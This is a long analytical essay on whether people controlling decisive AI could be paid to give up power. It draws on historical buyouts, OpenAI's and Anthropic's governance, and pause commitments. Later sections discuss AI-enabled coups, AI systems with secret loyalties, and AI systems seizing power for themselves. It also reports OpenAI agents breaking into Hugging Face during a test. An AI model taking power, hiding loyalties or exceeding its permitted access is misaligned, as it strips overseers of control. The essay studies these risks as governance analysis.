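In 1857 much of the Company's army in northern India rebelled. One of the rebel leaders was Nana Sahib, the adopted son of Baji Rao II, who had been the chief minister and effective head of the Maratha confederacy. The Company defeated Baji Rao in 1818 and paid him a large pension to live quietly far from his old capital. When he died in 1851, the Company refused to continue the payments to Nana Sahib. It had a respectable legal argument, because it had promised the pension only for Baji Rao's life. Historians disagree about how much this grievance drove Nana Sahib to rebel, but the money the Company saved looks very small compared with the cost of the war.

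The British Parliament took the government of India away from the Company in 1858. The directors had the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official, write a petition against it. They had good reason to resist, since they were losing their offices and their influence over appointments. The shareholders had much less reason, because the 1833 settlement had already separated their income from the work of governing. Under the *Government of India Act*, the Crown received India's revenues and could spend them only on the government of India, and these revenues continued to pay the dividend.

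Income and control had thus changed hands 25 years apart, an unusual sequence and perhaps a useful one. If investors in an AI company had a fixed income that did not depend on who ran its systems, they might not object when a government later took over. The executives would still object, as the directors did, and a buyer would need a separate way to deal with them.

The shareholders could have demanded their £12 million at this point, but they had no reason to hurry. Their dividend came to 5.25% of that sum a year, while safe British government stock paid little more than 3%, so they would have found it hard to earn as much elsewhere at the same risk.

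Parliament redeemed the dividend on the first date the agreement allowed. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 March 1873 vol 215 c217* records the Commons ordering the Speaker to give the Company notice that the dividend would end on 30 April 1874. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* then let the government offer holders other securities in exchange for their dividend, moved the guarantee fund to the minister responsible for India, and provided for the Company's dissolution. Over forty years the shareholders had collected about £25 million in dividends, and £12 million was still due to them at the agreed price.

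### Why Parliament kept its promise

Parliament may have kept paying the dividend partly out of honesty, but it also had little to gain by defaulting. Cancelling the dividend would have helped Indian taxpayers, who had no votes in Britain, and hurt British investors, many of whom could vote. A default would also have taken money from widows and orphans in England. The 1873 Act has clauses for executors, trustees and guardians of children, and for stock held by the Court of Chancery, which looked after other people's money.

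A default would also have alarmed lenders. The government of India owed roughly £100 million by the early 1870s and wanted to borrow more for railways and canals. If a default had raised the interest rate on that debt by about two-thirds of a percentage point, the extra interest would have cancelled the £630,000 saved. The comparison is rough, because the higher rate would have applied only as old loans came due, but it suggests even a modest loss of trust would have made default a poor deal.

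The shareholders were also harmless. There were a few thousand of them, they traded their stock freely, and most had never been to India. They couldn't have raised an army and retaken Bengal, so Parliament didn't have to fear that its payments would finance a return to power. In Debs's model, that fear leads successors to kill former dictators.

### Japan's stipends

Japan in the 1870s is a useful test case because the people paid to give up power included trained fighters. In 1871 the new central government abolished the domains of about 270 hereditary lords and took over the stipends the lords had paid their samurai warriors. These stipends took up around a third of government spending. In 1876 the government made it compulsory to exchange stipends for bonds, and it issued about 174 million yen of bonds to more than 300,000 people.

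The conversion also reduced incomes, and it deliberately cut the largest stipends most. These became bonds worth five years' income and paying 5% interest, so a great lord's annual income fell by three-quarters. The smallest became bonds worth up to 14 years' income and paying 7%, which cut annual income by only about 2%. But a great lord could still live very well on a quarter of his income, while many samurai had little to start with. In 1877, samurai in the south-west rose in the Satsuma Rebellion over several grievances, including the loss of their stipends and a ban on wearing swords. The government's new conscript army defeated them.

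The government paid the interest and redeemed the bonds over the following three decades. Many holders had put their bonds into newly founded banks, so a default would have brought down part of the country's financial system. But the government printed a great deal of money to pay for the war against the rebels, which raised prices sharply, so the holders' fixed interest bought less.

### Annuities and funded payments

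| Sellers | Buyer | Form of payment | Likely cost of default to the buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing court, one household | Weak republic with a changing leadership | Yearly allowance | Small at home, but a gift to Japan | Arrears, then expulsion after 12 years |
| Fewer than 300 Indian princes | Strong elected government | Yearly allowance under the constitution | Some loss of trust, more than offset by votes | Abolition after about 22 years |
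| A few thousand Company shareholders | Parliament, using Indian revenues | Fixed dividend, guarantee fund and redemption price | Dearer loans and angry investors | 40 years of dividends, then redemption |
| Over 300,000 Japanese lords and samurai | New government gaining strength | Bonds that holders could sell | Loss of credit and failing banks | Full payment in money that had lost value |

A pension is not safe just because the buyer can pay it. The Chinese republic often could not pay, but India could easily have afforded the princes' privy purses and chose to stop paying them. India's princes lacked the protection of a group of other people who would also suffer if the payments stopped. The Company's shareholders and the Japanese bondholders had that protection because their claims looked much like everybody else's savings.

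Suppose a government owes a former ruler 100 a year and owes ordinary lenders 5,000. If it stops paying the ruler, lenders may reasonably conclude that it dislikes rulers and feel no less safe themselves. Even if they ask for one extra percentage point of interest, that costs the government only 50 a year once it has renewed its loans, so defaulting still saves it 50 a year. Now suppose the government had instead given the ruler ordinary government bonds at the start, and he has sold most of them to banks and pension funds. The government can no longer single him out. It would have to default on its bonds in general, and would lose far more than 100 a year.

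Funded payment therefore suits a seller who distrusts the buyer, but it is less attractive to a buyer who distrusts the seller, because the buyer cannot recover cash or bonds that the seller has already sold. The Chinese republic could have cut off Puyi's allowance after the restoration of 1917, and the threat of doing so might have restrained the adults around him if the republic had been paying reliably. Parliament needed no such threat against the company's shareholders. A single holder of decisive AI who might have kept a copy of the weights resembles the Qing court much more than those shareholders, so a buyer would want to hold back part of the payment.

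Neither form protects a seller against rising prices. The princes and the samurai were owed fixed sums of money, and inflation reduced their value without any government having to break its word. The Company's shareholders avoided this largely by luck, because Britain was on the gold standard and prices were fairly stable over the forty years. A modern seller would presumably ask for payments that rise with prices, or for shares in many businesses.

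These four bargains can't show how much the form of payment mattered by itself, because the sellers differed in so many other ways. Japan's government might have honoured plain pensions too, and India's might have found a way to cancel bonds. The argument about lenders also assumes that the buyer needs to borrow, as Britain, India and Japan all did. A public body that had just acquired decisive AI might earn so much from it, or be so hard to refuse, that it no longer cared what lenders thought.

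## What AI companies have offered and accepted for control

The East India Company's shareholders gave up control of a government but kept receiving an income. AI companies have mostly done the opposite, selling or offering a share of their income while the people who run them keep control. The one serious attempt to sell control of a leading AI developer involved OpenAI, where the seller was a charity.

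### The charity that controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, says that by 2019 the nonprofit had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, at as much as 100 times their investment in some cases, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

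In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. The employees had a financial interest in the business, as Chan Loui points out, while the nonprofit had hardly anyone to speak for it. The board had complete legal control but could not use it against people whose work it needed. If the board had had AI that could do that work, it might have ignored their threat.

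In 2024 OpenAI's managers planned to buy out the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The nonprofit would have become a grant-making foundation with a minority stake.

People discussing the plan mentioned giving the nonprofit a stake worth $37.5 billion, and Wiblin had heard that $80 billion might be fairer. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $157 billion, making these stakes 24% and 51% of the company. Wiblin pointed out that the company was probably worth more without the nonprofit in charge, because investors feared that its board might stop something profitable for the good of humanity. If OpenAI were worth $100 billion under the nonprofit's control and $157 billion without it, ending that control would create $57 billion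 in value, and investors could afford to offer the nonprofit most of that on top of the value of its existing claims.

Chan Loui doubted that any sum could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, since it existed to guard against bad AI and had raised money only for that purpose. Wiblin added that foundations in this field struggle to spend more than a few billion dollars well. A charity could therefore reasonably refuse an offer that an ordinary owner would take. But the nonprofit's control may already have been mostly nominal after the failed attempt to remove Altman. If so, selling for as much as possible was perhaps its best remaining choice.

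### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, ran a competitor, xAI, and was already suing to stop the restructuring. Altman publicly turned him down within hours and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days after it arrived, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale, even though there was a plan to transfer control to OpenAI's own investors.

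Musk's bid was more than two and a half times the $37.5 billion figure, so it made a cheap sale to insiders harder to defend. It is less useful as a measure of what control was worth. Two days after he made the bid, his lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if the board abandoned the conversion, which suggests that he wanted to block the plan at least as much as he wanted to buy.

The refusal is also weak evidence of how ambitious people weigh money against power, because the directors could not have kept the money, which would have belonged to the charity. The law required them to judge any offer by its effect on the charity's mission, and they had an obvious reason to think that selling to a competitor would harm it. Altman would probably have lost his job, so he had a personal reason to refuse, but he was only one of the directors.

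The buyers in OpenAI's plan also differed from the buyer in a buyout, because they were managers and investors who wanted to free the company from a body that was supposed to act for the public. If the plan had succeeded, control would have moved further from the public.

### What the foundation kept

State law gave the public a representative in these negotiations. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and her office noted that OpenAI's were "all of humanity". She opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general also took part. Both could have gone to court to stop the deal.

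OpenAI backed down in May 2025 and announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said that many people there had once thought only a trusted few should have AGI, but that it now wanted AGI to be a tool for everyone. That would let everyone use AGI, but the announcement did not offer the public a say in what it may do. Some critics also objected to the revised plan. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with the law and would continue to.

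The parties settled in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks.

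The foundation kept control through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release.

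The foundation therefore kept control and still got about the same fraction of the company that people had expected it to receive for giving control up. In exchange, it gave up its claim to profits above the caps. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps allowed all investors together to earn $1 trillion. If OpenAI made $20 trillion, the foundation would have received $19 trillion under the old terms, while a 26% share would give it $5.2 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. If OpenAI made only $500 billion, the foundation might have received very little under the old terms, while the new ones would give it $130 billion. The settlement is better for the foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success and much worse if it comes to dominate the economy, which decisive AI would make possible.

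OpenAI's foundation could still sell its control of the company. The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N share to the foundation's board, which must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of OpenAI's critics, found that in September 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people would be on both sides of any future sale. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the foundation's powers would survive one.

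It is uncertain how much the foundation controls in practice. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Testimony in 2026 from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is some evidence against this. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. But the committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and critics could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

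Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit, which sought to undo the conversion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the case, so the trial did not settle whether the foundation had received a fair exchange.

### Five per cent for the government

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the United States government 5% of the company. At the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, and other AI companies would give similar stakes. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's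 *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

OpenAI is not known to have offered any votes or board seats with the shares, and The Next Web lists voting rights among the questions still open. Under the 2025 settlement, OpenAI generally needs the foundation's written approval to give any other class of share a vote on directors. The nearest precedent, the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, came without a board seat. Asked later in the year about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump pointed to the Intel deal and said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

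With only ordinary shares, the public would gain wealth and the company would keep control, the reverse of a buyout. The shares could still be worth having, because if AI companies take over much of the economy, people who own part of them will share in the profits even if they lose their jobs. The Intel stake has been a good investment so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion.

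But the sums are small for each person. OpenAI's 5% comes to a one-time $125 or so per American. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke consider this far too little, since maintaining Social Security benefits alone will require another $2.6 trillion by 2032.

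Other critics worry about the gift's effect on regulation. OpenAI made the proposal within days of Washington delaying its GPT-5.6 model, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. A government that owned shares would lose money by blocking a model. If a ban cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. That is minor for a state that spends trillions a year, but it might matter more to a politician who had promised voters an annual AI dividend. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post opposing the plan, concedes that governments regulate industries that bring them revenue, such as the cigarette industry.

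Non-voting shares also depend on somebody making the company pay. Courts can do that now, but if OpenAI later had decisive AI, the public would be unable to enforce its dividend, just as the former ruler in Acemoglu's model cannot enforce the pension.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would take 50% of the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax. The Free Press Journal reports that the government would receive voting shares and board seats, and could block decisions. The owners would receive nothing in return, so this would be partial nationalisation rather than a purchase. The bill would work only if the companies were still too weak to resist the tax.

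### Founders who kept the votes

Anthropic's founders had to decide about control when the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The company created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The classes that matter most for control are these:

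| Share | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, billions of shares | Public investors, employees, founders and others | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| Class F, one share | An entity belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Class T, one share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four of the seven directors |

The trust's independent trustees are supposed to keep the company from serving only its shareholders. In the first draft of the prospectus, the trust was the only special source of control. A later draft added the founders' share, which carries no right to profits and has no fixed expiry date, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). So the founders gave themselves more control shortly before selling part of the company.

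Anthropic's founders were already extremely rich. Based on the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and the seven together held roughly an eighth of the company. With one vote per share, they could easily have been outvoted. A buyer could not tempt such people much with a secure fortune, since they already had one and still did not settle for one vote per share.

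Their reason might be attachment to control or fear of what investors would do with it. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and Reuters, cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, describes the structure as protection from investor pressure. Some details support the Reuters description. The founders let an independent trust choose most of the board, and their special share will disappear once most of them have left. If they cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so the arrangement is consistent with either motive.

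Investors accepted these terms and paid $81.3 billion for about 980 million shares, at a price above the advertised range, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the prospectus had warned them they could not change the outcome of a vote. The sale confirms that a company can sell a share of its income without giving up control when buyers mainly want the income. It doesn't show what the founders' control is worth, because nobody trades shares that carry it.

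Other founders are also keeping control of their companies. The Legal 500 reports that shareholders have gone to court in Delaware over a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

### Pausing if others pause

A pause in development is a much smaller concession than a sale, and the companies have mainly made it conditional on restraint by their rivals. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the February 2026 version, it no longer promises this when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The leading AI company has recently changed every couple of months, so the promise would seldom apply.

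A serious argument for the change is that the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He has said that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Altman has also backed deliberate pacing, but Trump rejected it, citing competition with China.

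Whether agreement among executives would be enough to sustain a pause depends on what each company would do if it trusted the others to pause. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 3, a race at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If racing while the other pauses is worth 2, each will pause once it is confident that the other will. If racing while the other pauses is worth 4, each will cheat, and only enforcement can sustain the pause. A chief executive loses nothing by endorsing pacing in either case, so the endorsements aren't evidence of which case is real. Accepting outside inspectors with the power to stop a training run would be better evidence.

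Anthropic could probably afford a short pause. At the end of September 2026, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal, and owed $69.8 billion over the next 12 months on its commitments for computing and other purchases. It could have paid those bills for a year without releasing anything new. A pause of several years would be harder, because the commitments total about $895 billion. Paying Anthropic only for lost sales would not address its stated worry about rivals. A government could address that worry by requiring every company under its authority to pause, though American law would not bind Chinese developers.

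Anthropic's public statements don't entirely agree. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not mention rivals. If he meant this literally, he has promised more than the February policy does, but outsiders would find it hard to hold him to it.

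Companies sometimes pause voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and as its forthcoming model, Astra, approached a critical level of cyber capability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This is good evidence that a company will stop for weeks when it is alarmed by its own systems, but weak evidence that it would stop for years or permanently.

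OpenAI has also made a promise that resembles giving up control without payment. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain found that the commitment was still on OpenAI's website but that the company had given little sign of how it would carry it out. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. The promise applies only when another project is close to building AGI first, so it would not require OpenAI to give up decisive AI of its own.

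### Prices before anyone has decisive AI

All of these bargains took place under laws the companies had to obey. Two state attorneys general made OpenAI change its plan because they could take the company to court. When they settled, California's attorney general told TIME that, given the concessions, he would not oppose the deal in court. A holder of decisive AI might have no reason to fear a court, so OpenAI's 2025 concessions are a poor guide to what such a holder would concede.

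Share prices are also a poor guide to what a holder of decisive AI would demand, because they average over many possible futures. Suppose investors think a company has a 1% chance of obtaining decisive AI, and that it would then be worth $20 trillion to them. That possibility adds only $200 billion to the company's price today. If the company did obtain it, the holder would ask for closer to $20 trillion, and perhaps far more if they wanted to rule.

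No public body is known to have offered the people who run a leading AI company a fortune to hand over control of it, so there is also no known refusal of such an offer to study. Musk wanted control for his own group, OpenAI's managers wanted to escape oversight, and the US government has discussed shares without asking for control.

Asking Anthropic's founders now what price they would accept for the company's Class F share could be informative. The share carries no income, so any price they named would be for control alone. They might refuse to name one, and a refusal would be ambiguous for the same reasons as their choice of share structure. Any price would also cover only a majority of votes in a company that still has to obey the law, which is worth much less than the power to overrule states.

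## Whether a holder of decisive AI would sell

Few writers have asked directly what it would take to buy out someone who is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. The relevant arguments come mostly from work on how people with different aims might share a much richer future, and on how a small group might use AI to take over a country. These arguments give a holder good reasons to sell while his power is uncertain, but much weaker ones once it is secure.

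### Wants that a small share would satisfy

The case for expecting a sale starts with how rich AI could make the world. Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and AI raises it a thousandfold. One millionth of the new total would be $100 billion a year, about five times the fortune that each of Anthropic's founders held when the company listed its shares. A holder who mainly wants comfort, health and security for his family could get these from a tiny share. Bostrom's comparison of ten solar systems with a thousand galaxies rests on the same idea.

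In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler applies this reasoning to rivals. When resources are fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses. If resources are about to grow a thousandfold, both sides can become far richer, and how they divide the total matters much less to each. He illustrates this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction.

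Suppose two rivals each start with half of everything. If the total grows a thousandfold and they still split it evenly, each becomes 1,000 times richer. A rival who grabbed 90% would become 1,800 times richer, but on the logarithmic scale his gain would be only about 9% larger than under an even split. A grab with more than an 8% chance of failing would be a mistake, even if failure just left him where he started. Drexler adds that a war could destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over.

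Drexler's argument depends on the holder making a single decision about the whole increase. Most people would care far more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year than about going from $100 million to $200 million, but someone who already has $100 million may come to see the next doubling differently. A holder who gains power in small steps might repeatedly compare a great deal with slightly more, and never face a choice between his present life and an immense fortune. Drexler accepts that people who value power over others remain a problem, since growth can't give everyone more of that.

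### Wants that no share would satisfy

Some wants keep growing with the resources available. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several examples. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want as many happy copies of himself as possible, collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to himself. These wants aren't altruistic, and even a billion times a billion dollars wouldn't fully satisfy them.

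Such wants become more important as people get richer. Once a holder has satisfied his ordinary wants, he can spend further wealth only on the wants that remain, however minor they were when he was poorer. A holder who is 90% interested in a comfortable life and 10% interested in filling the universe with monuments would spend nearly all of a vast fortune on monuments. A buyer who judged him by how he lives today could badly underestimate his price.

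The behaviour of billionaires gives this worry some support. According to Forethought, they own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would be $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6% of that return. If they had run out of personal uses for money, one might expect them to give more. But yearly gifts exclude bequests, and much of their wealth is shares in companies they run. Giving those shares away could mean losing control of the companies, so low giving may partly reflect attachment to control rather than to money.

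Founders bargain for control separately from money. In 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, was raising $2 billion for her seven-month-old company, Thinking Machines Lab, at a valuation of $10 billion. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals complete board control* (2025) relays a report that the deal would give her a board vote equal to all the others combined, plus one. She might have wanted control for its own sake or to protect her research plans from impatient investors. Either way, someone who insists on outvoting her whole board that early seems unlikely to give up control easily later.

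A holder with an ideal may be harder to buy out than one who enjoys power. He might think he would govern well, or that AI advisers would help him work out what is right. Forethought found that surprisingly many readers of the essay's drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future under the right conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken, and a dictator could do the same with AI. People who reflect carefully from different starting points may also reach different conclusions.

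This is a strong reason for the public not to rely on a benevolent holder. It is less useful for persuading him to sell, because he would first have to doubt his own judgement. If he took enormous risks to build decisive AI because he trusts no one else with it, he has probably already considered such doubts and set them aside.

### Trading one aim for another

People with strong ideals can sometimes still bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most owners care about them less than he does. A few sentimental owners will refuse. The public could similarly buy self-government from a holder who cares more about something else.

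In their larger example, most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, no matter where. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy the two groups can reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. A holder whose ambitions lay mostly in distant space might accept such a division and leave the government of Earth to its inhabitants. But he would need powerful AI to carry out his plans, so the people of Earth would have to be able to defend themselves against it.

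Trade works badly when both sides want the same thing for incompatible purposes. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob. A holder who wants all of humanity to follow his religion or political system has the same problem with the public that Annie has with Bob. He wants to decide how people live, the public wants to decide for itself, and no number of galaxies offered to him would resolve that conflict.

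Even rivals of this kind might compromise if neither could be sure of winning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of deep ecologists, who value wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering in it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth nothing. If they are evenly matched, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. A compromise that preserves most habitats but reduces the worst suffering might be worth 70 to each, so both should accept it. But if the ecologists had a 95% chance of winning, they would refuse anything worth less than 95 to them.

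A strong holder may also be able to get paid without selling. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a person can extract resources by threatening something that others care about. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob pays her. A holder of decisive AI could likewise demand money in exchange for not using it, keep the system, and demand more the following year. Unless keeping the system puts him in danger, he has little reason to sell it for a single payment when it could bring him payments indefinitely.

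### The danger in keeping power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects as most likely to use AI to seize power. It mainly warns about how easy this could become.

Secret loyalties, one of the dangers in the report, also threaten the holder. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to obey its official controller but actually serves someone else, and this could be hard to detect. An engineer or a foreign government might have tampered with the holder's system before he used it, so a chief executive who has not personally checked the system can't be certain that it would put him in charge.

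The system might also obey nobody. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who tried to take over with AI would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because he would have to rely on it to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it at the same time. A dictator can play treacherous generals off against one another, but if a holder relies on thousands of copies of one system, they may all turn against him together.

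This is a good reason for him not to attempt a takeover, but it doesn't necessarily make selling safer. If the buyer kept using the same treacherous system, it could take the seller's fortune as easily as it could have taken his power. Selling helps him only if the buyer would supervise the system better or switch it off. The commenter also notes that if AI systems took over a country and then handed power back to the person who had instructed them, that would be evidence of their loyalty. A holder whose systems did this would therefore have less reason to sell afterwards.

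### A price for giving up power

An illustrative formula, not taken from any of these works, shows how these considerations combine. Let 100 be everything the holder would control if he kept power, and let p be the chance that he would keep it. If he sells, the buyer promises him a fortune x and pays it with probability s. He gets nothing if he loses power or the buyer cheats him.

The holder values wealth x at x^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, each additional unit of wealth is worth as much to him as the last. If γ is 0.5, having 100 units is worth ten times as much to him as having 1, and if γ is 0.1, only about 1.6 times as much. A holder with a low γ gains little from having more than a modest fortune.

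Keeping power is worth p × 100^γ to him, and selling is worth s × x^γ. He should sell if the second is at least as large as the first, so his lowest price is

x = 100(p/s)^(1/γ).

If p is 0.8 and s is 0.9, the price is 79 when γ is 0.5 and 31 when γ is 0.1. For a promise of payment that is 90% reliable, the table shows how the price changes with the holder's chance of keeping power.

| Chance of keeping power | Price if γ = 1 | Price if γ = 0.5 | Price if γ = 0.1 |
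|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 4.9 | Less than 0.01 |
| 50% | 56 | 31 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 89 | 79 | 31 |
| 95% | 106 | 111 | 172 |

The prices in the bottom row are all above 100, so the holder would refuse even if the buyer offered everything that exists. This happens whenever s is below p. In that case, the holder with the most modest wants is the hardest to persuade. Someone who would be almost satisfied with 1 has little use for 100, so extra money can't make up for a greater risk of ending up with nothing.

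Modest wants therefore lower the price only if selling is safer than ruling. The argument that AI leaders would sell because nobody needs a trillion dollars leaves out this condition. Decisive AI pushes p towards 1, so the promise must be almost certain to be kept. If p is 99% and s is 99.5%, the holder with a γ of 0.1 still wants about 95.

The price could also rise suddenly. Suppose a fortune of 1 gives the holder 90% of the satisfaction of having everything, and the remaining 10% grows steadily with further wealth. With the same 90% reliable promise, a payment of 1 is enough if his chance of keeping power is at most 81%. At 85% he wants 45, and at 90% he wants everything. A buyer who waited for slightly clearer evidence that the AI was decisive could therefore face a much higher price.

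The formula leaves out any pleasure in control. If that pleasure added 17% to the price, as the Zurich students' premium might suggest, the prices would rise only from 79 and 31 to about 92 and 36. But if it added 17% to the satisfaction of ruling, they would rise to about 108 and 148, and no sale would be possible. Even a mild liking for power can make control too expensive to buy from someone who has little use for more money.

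Most AI executives are already rich, so it is also wrong to assume that failure would leave them with nothing. Suppose the holder would still have a private fortune of 0.01 if he lost power or the buyer cheated him. With a γ of 0.1, his price then rises from 31 to 50, because a failed gamble on power would hurt him less. His price would fall if losing power meant death or prison but being cheated only left him poorer.

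### Rivals who would replace the seller

A holder who sells to a public body has to consider who might take power from the buyer. A competitor that built an equally powerful system soon after the sale could overthrow the buyer, and would then have no reason to continue the payments. In the example with a p of 0.8, suppose the buyer is 90% likely to keep its word if it stays in control. A 5% chance that a rival overthrows the buyer raises the two prices from 79 and 31 to about 88 and 51. If the chance is above 11%, the holder should refuse any offer.

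A close rival also threatens a holder who doesn't sell. This lowers p and makes him more willing to sell, but the rival also lowers s unless the buyer can stop it. A government might be better able to do this than a company, since it can regulate or shut down domestic rivals while they are still weak. A foreign rival would be much harder to stop. A government that offered to restrain other developers might therefore be able to pay less than one that offered only money.

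A holder with an ideal may care more about who rules next than about the payment. Suppose he rates a world under his own control at 100, one under the buyer at 90, and one under his worst rival at 0. If he has an 80% chance of keeping power and would otherwise lose it to that rival, he should hand over control even without payment, as long as the buyer is more than 89% likely to keep the rival out. If he rates the buyer's government at only 70, he should refuse even if it is certain to keep the rival out. He might still accept if he could influence how the buyer governs, but the public would then give back some of the control it was trying to obtain.

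Every developer that thinks this way could refuse to sell for fear of the others, just as it could refuse to pause. The buyer could ask each developer whether it would accept restraint if all the others were equally restrained, without having to decide which is the most responsible. A developer that still refused would show that it had reasons other than fear of competitors.

### When machines do the work

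Automation also affects the bargain. *Liberty by Design* argues that it would make seizing power easier and more rewarding. A ruler whose machines did the work would control both production and the army.

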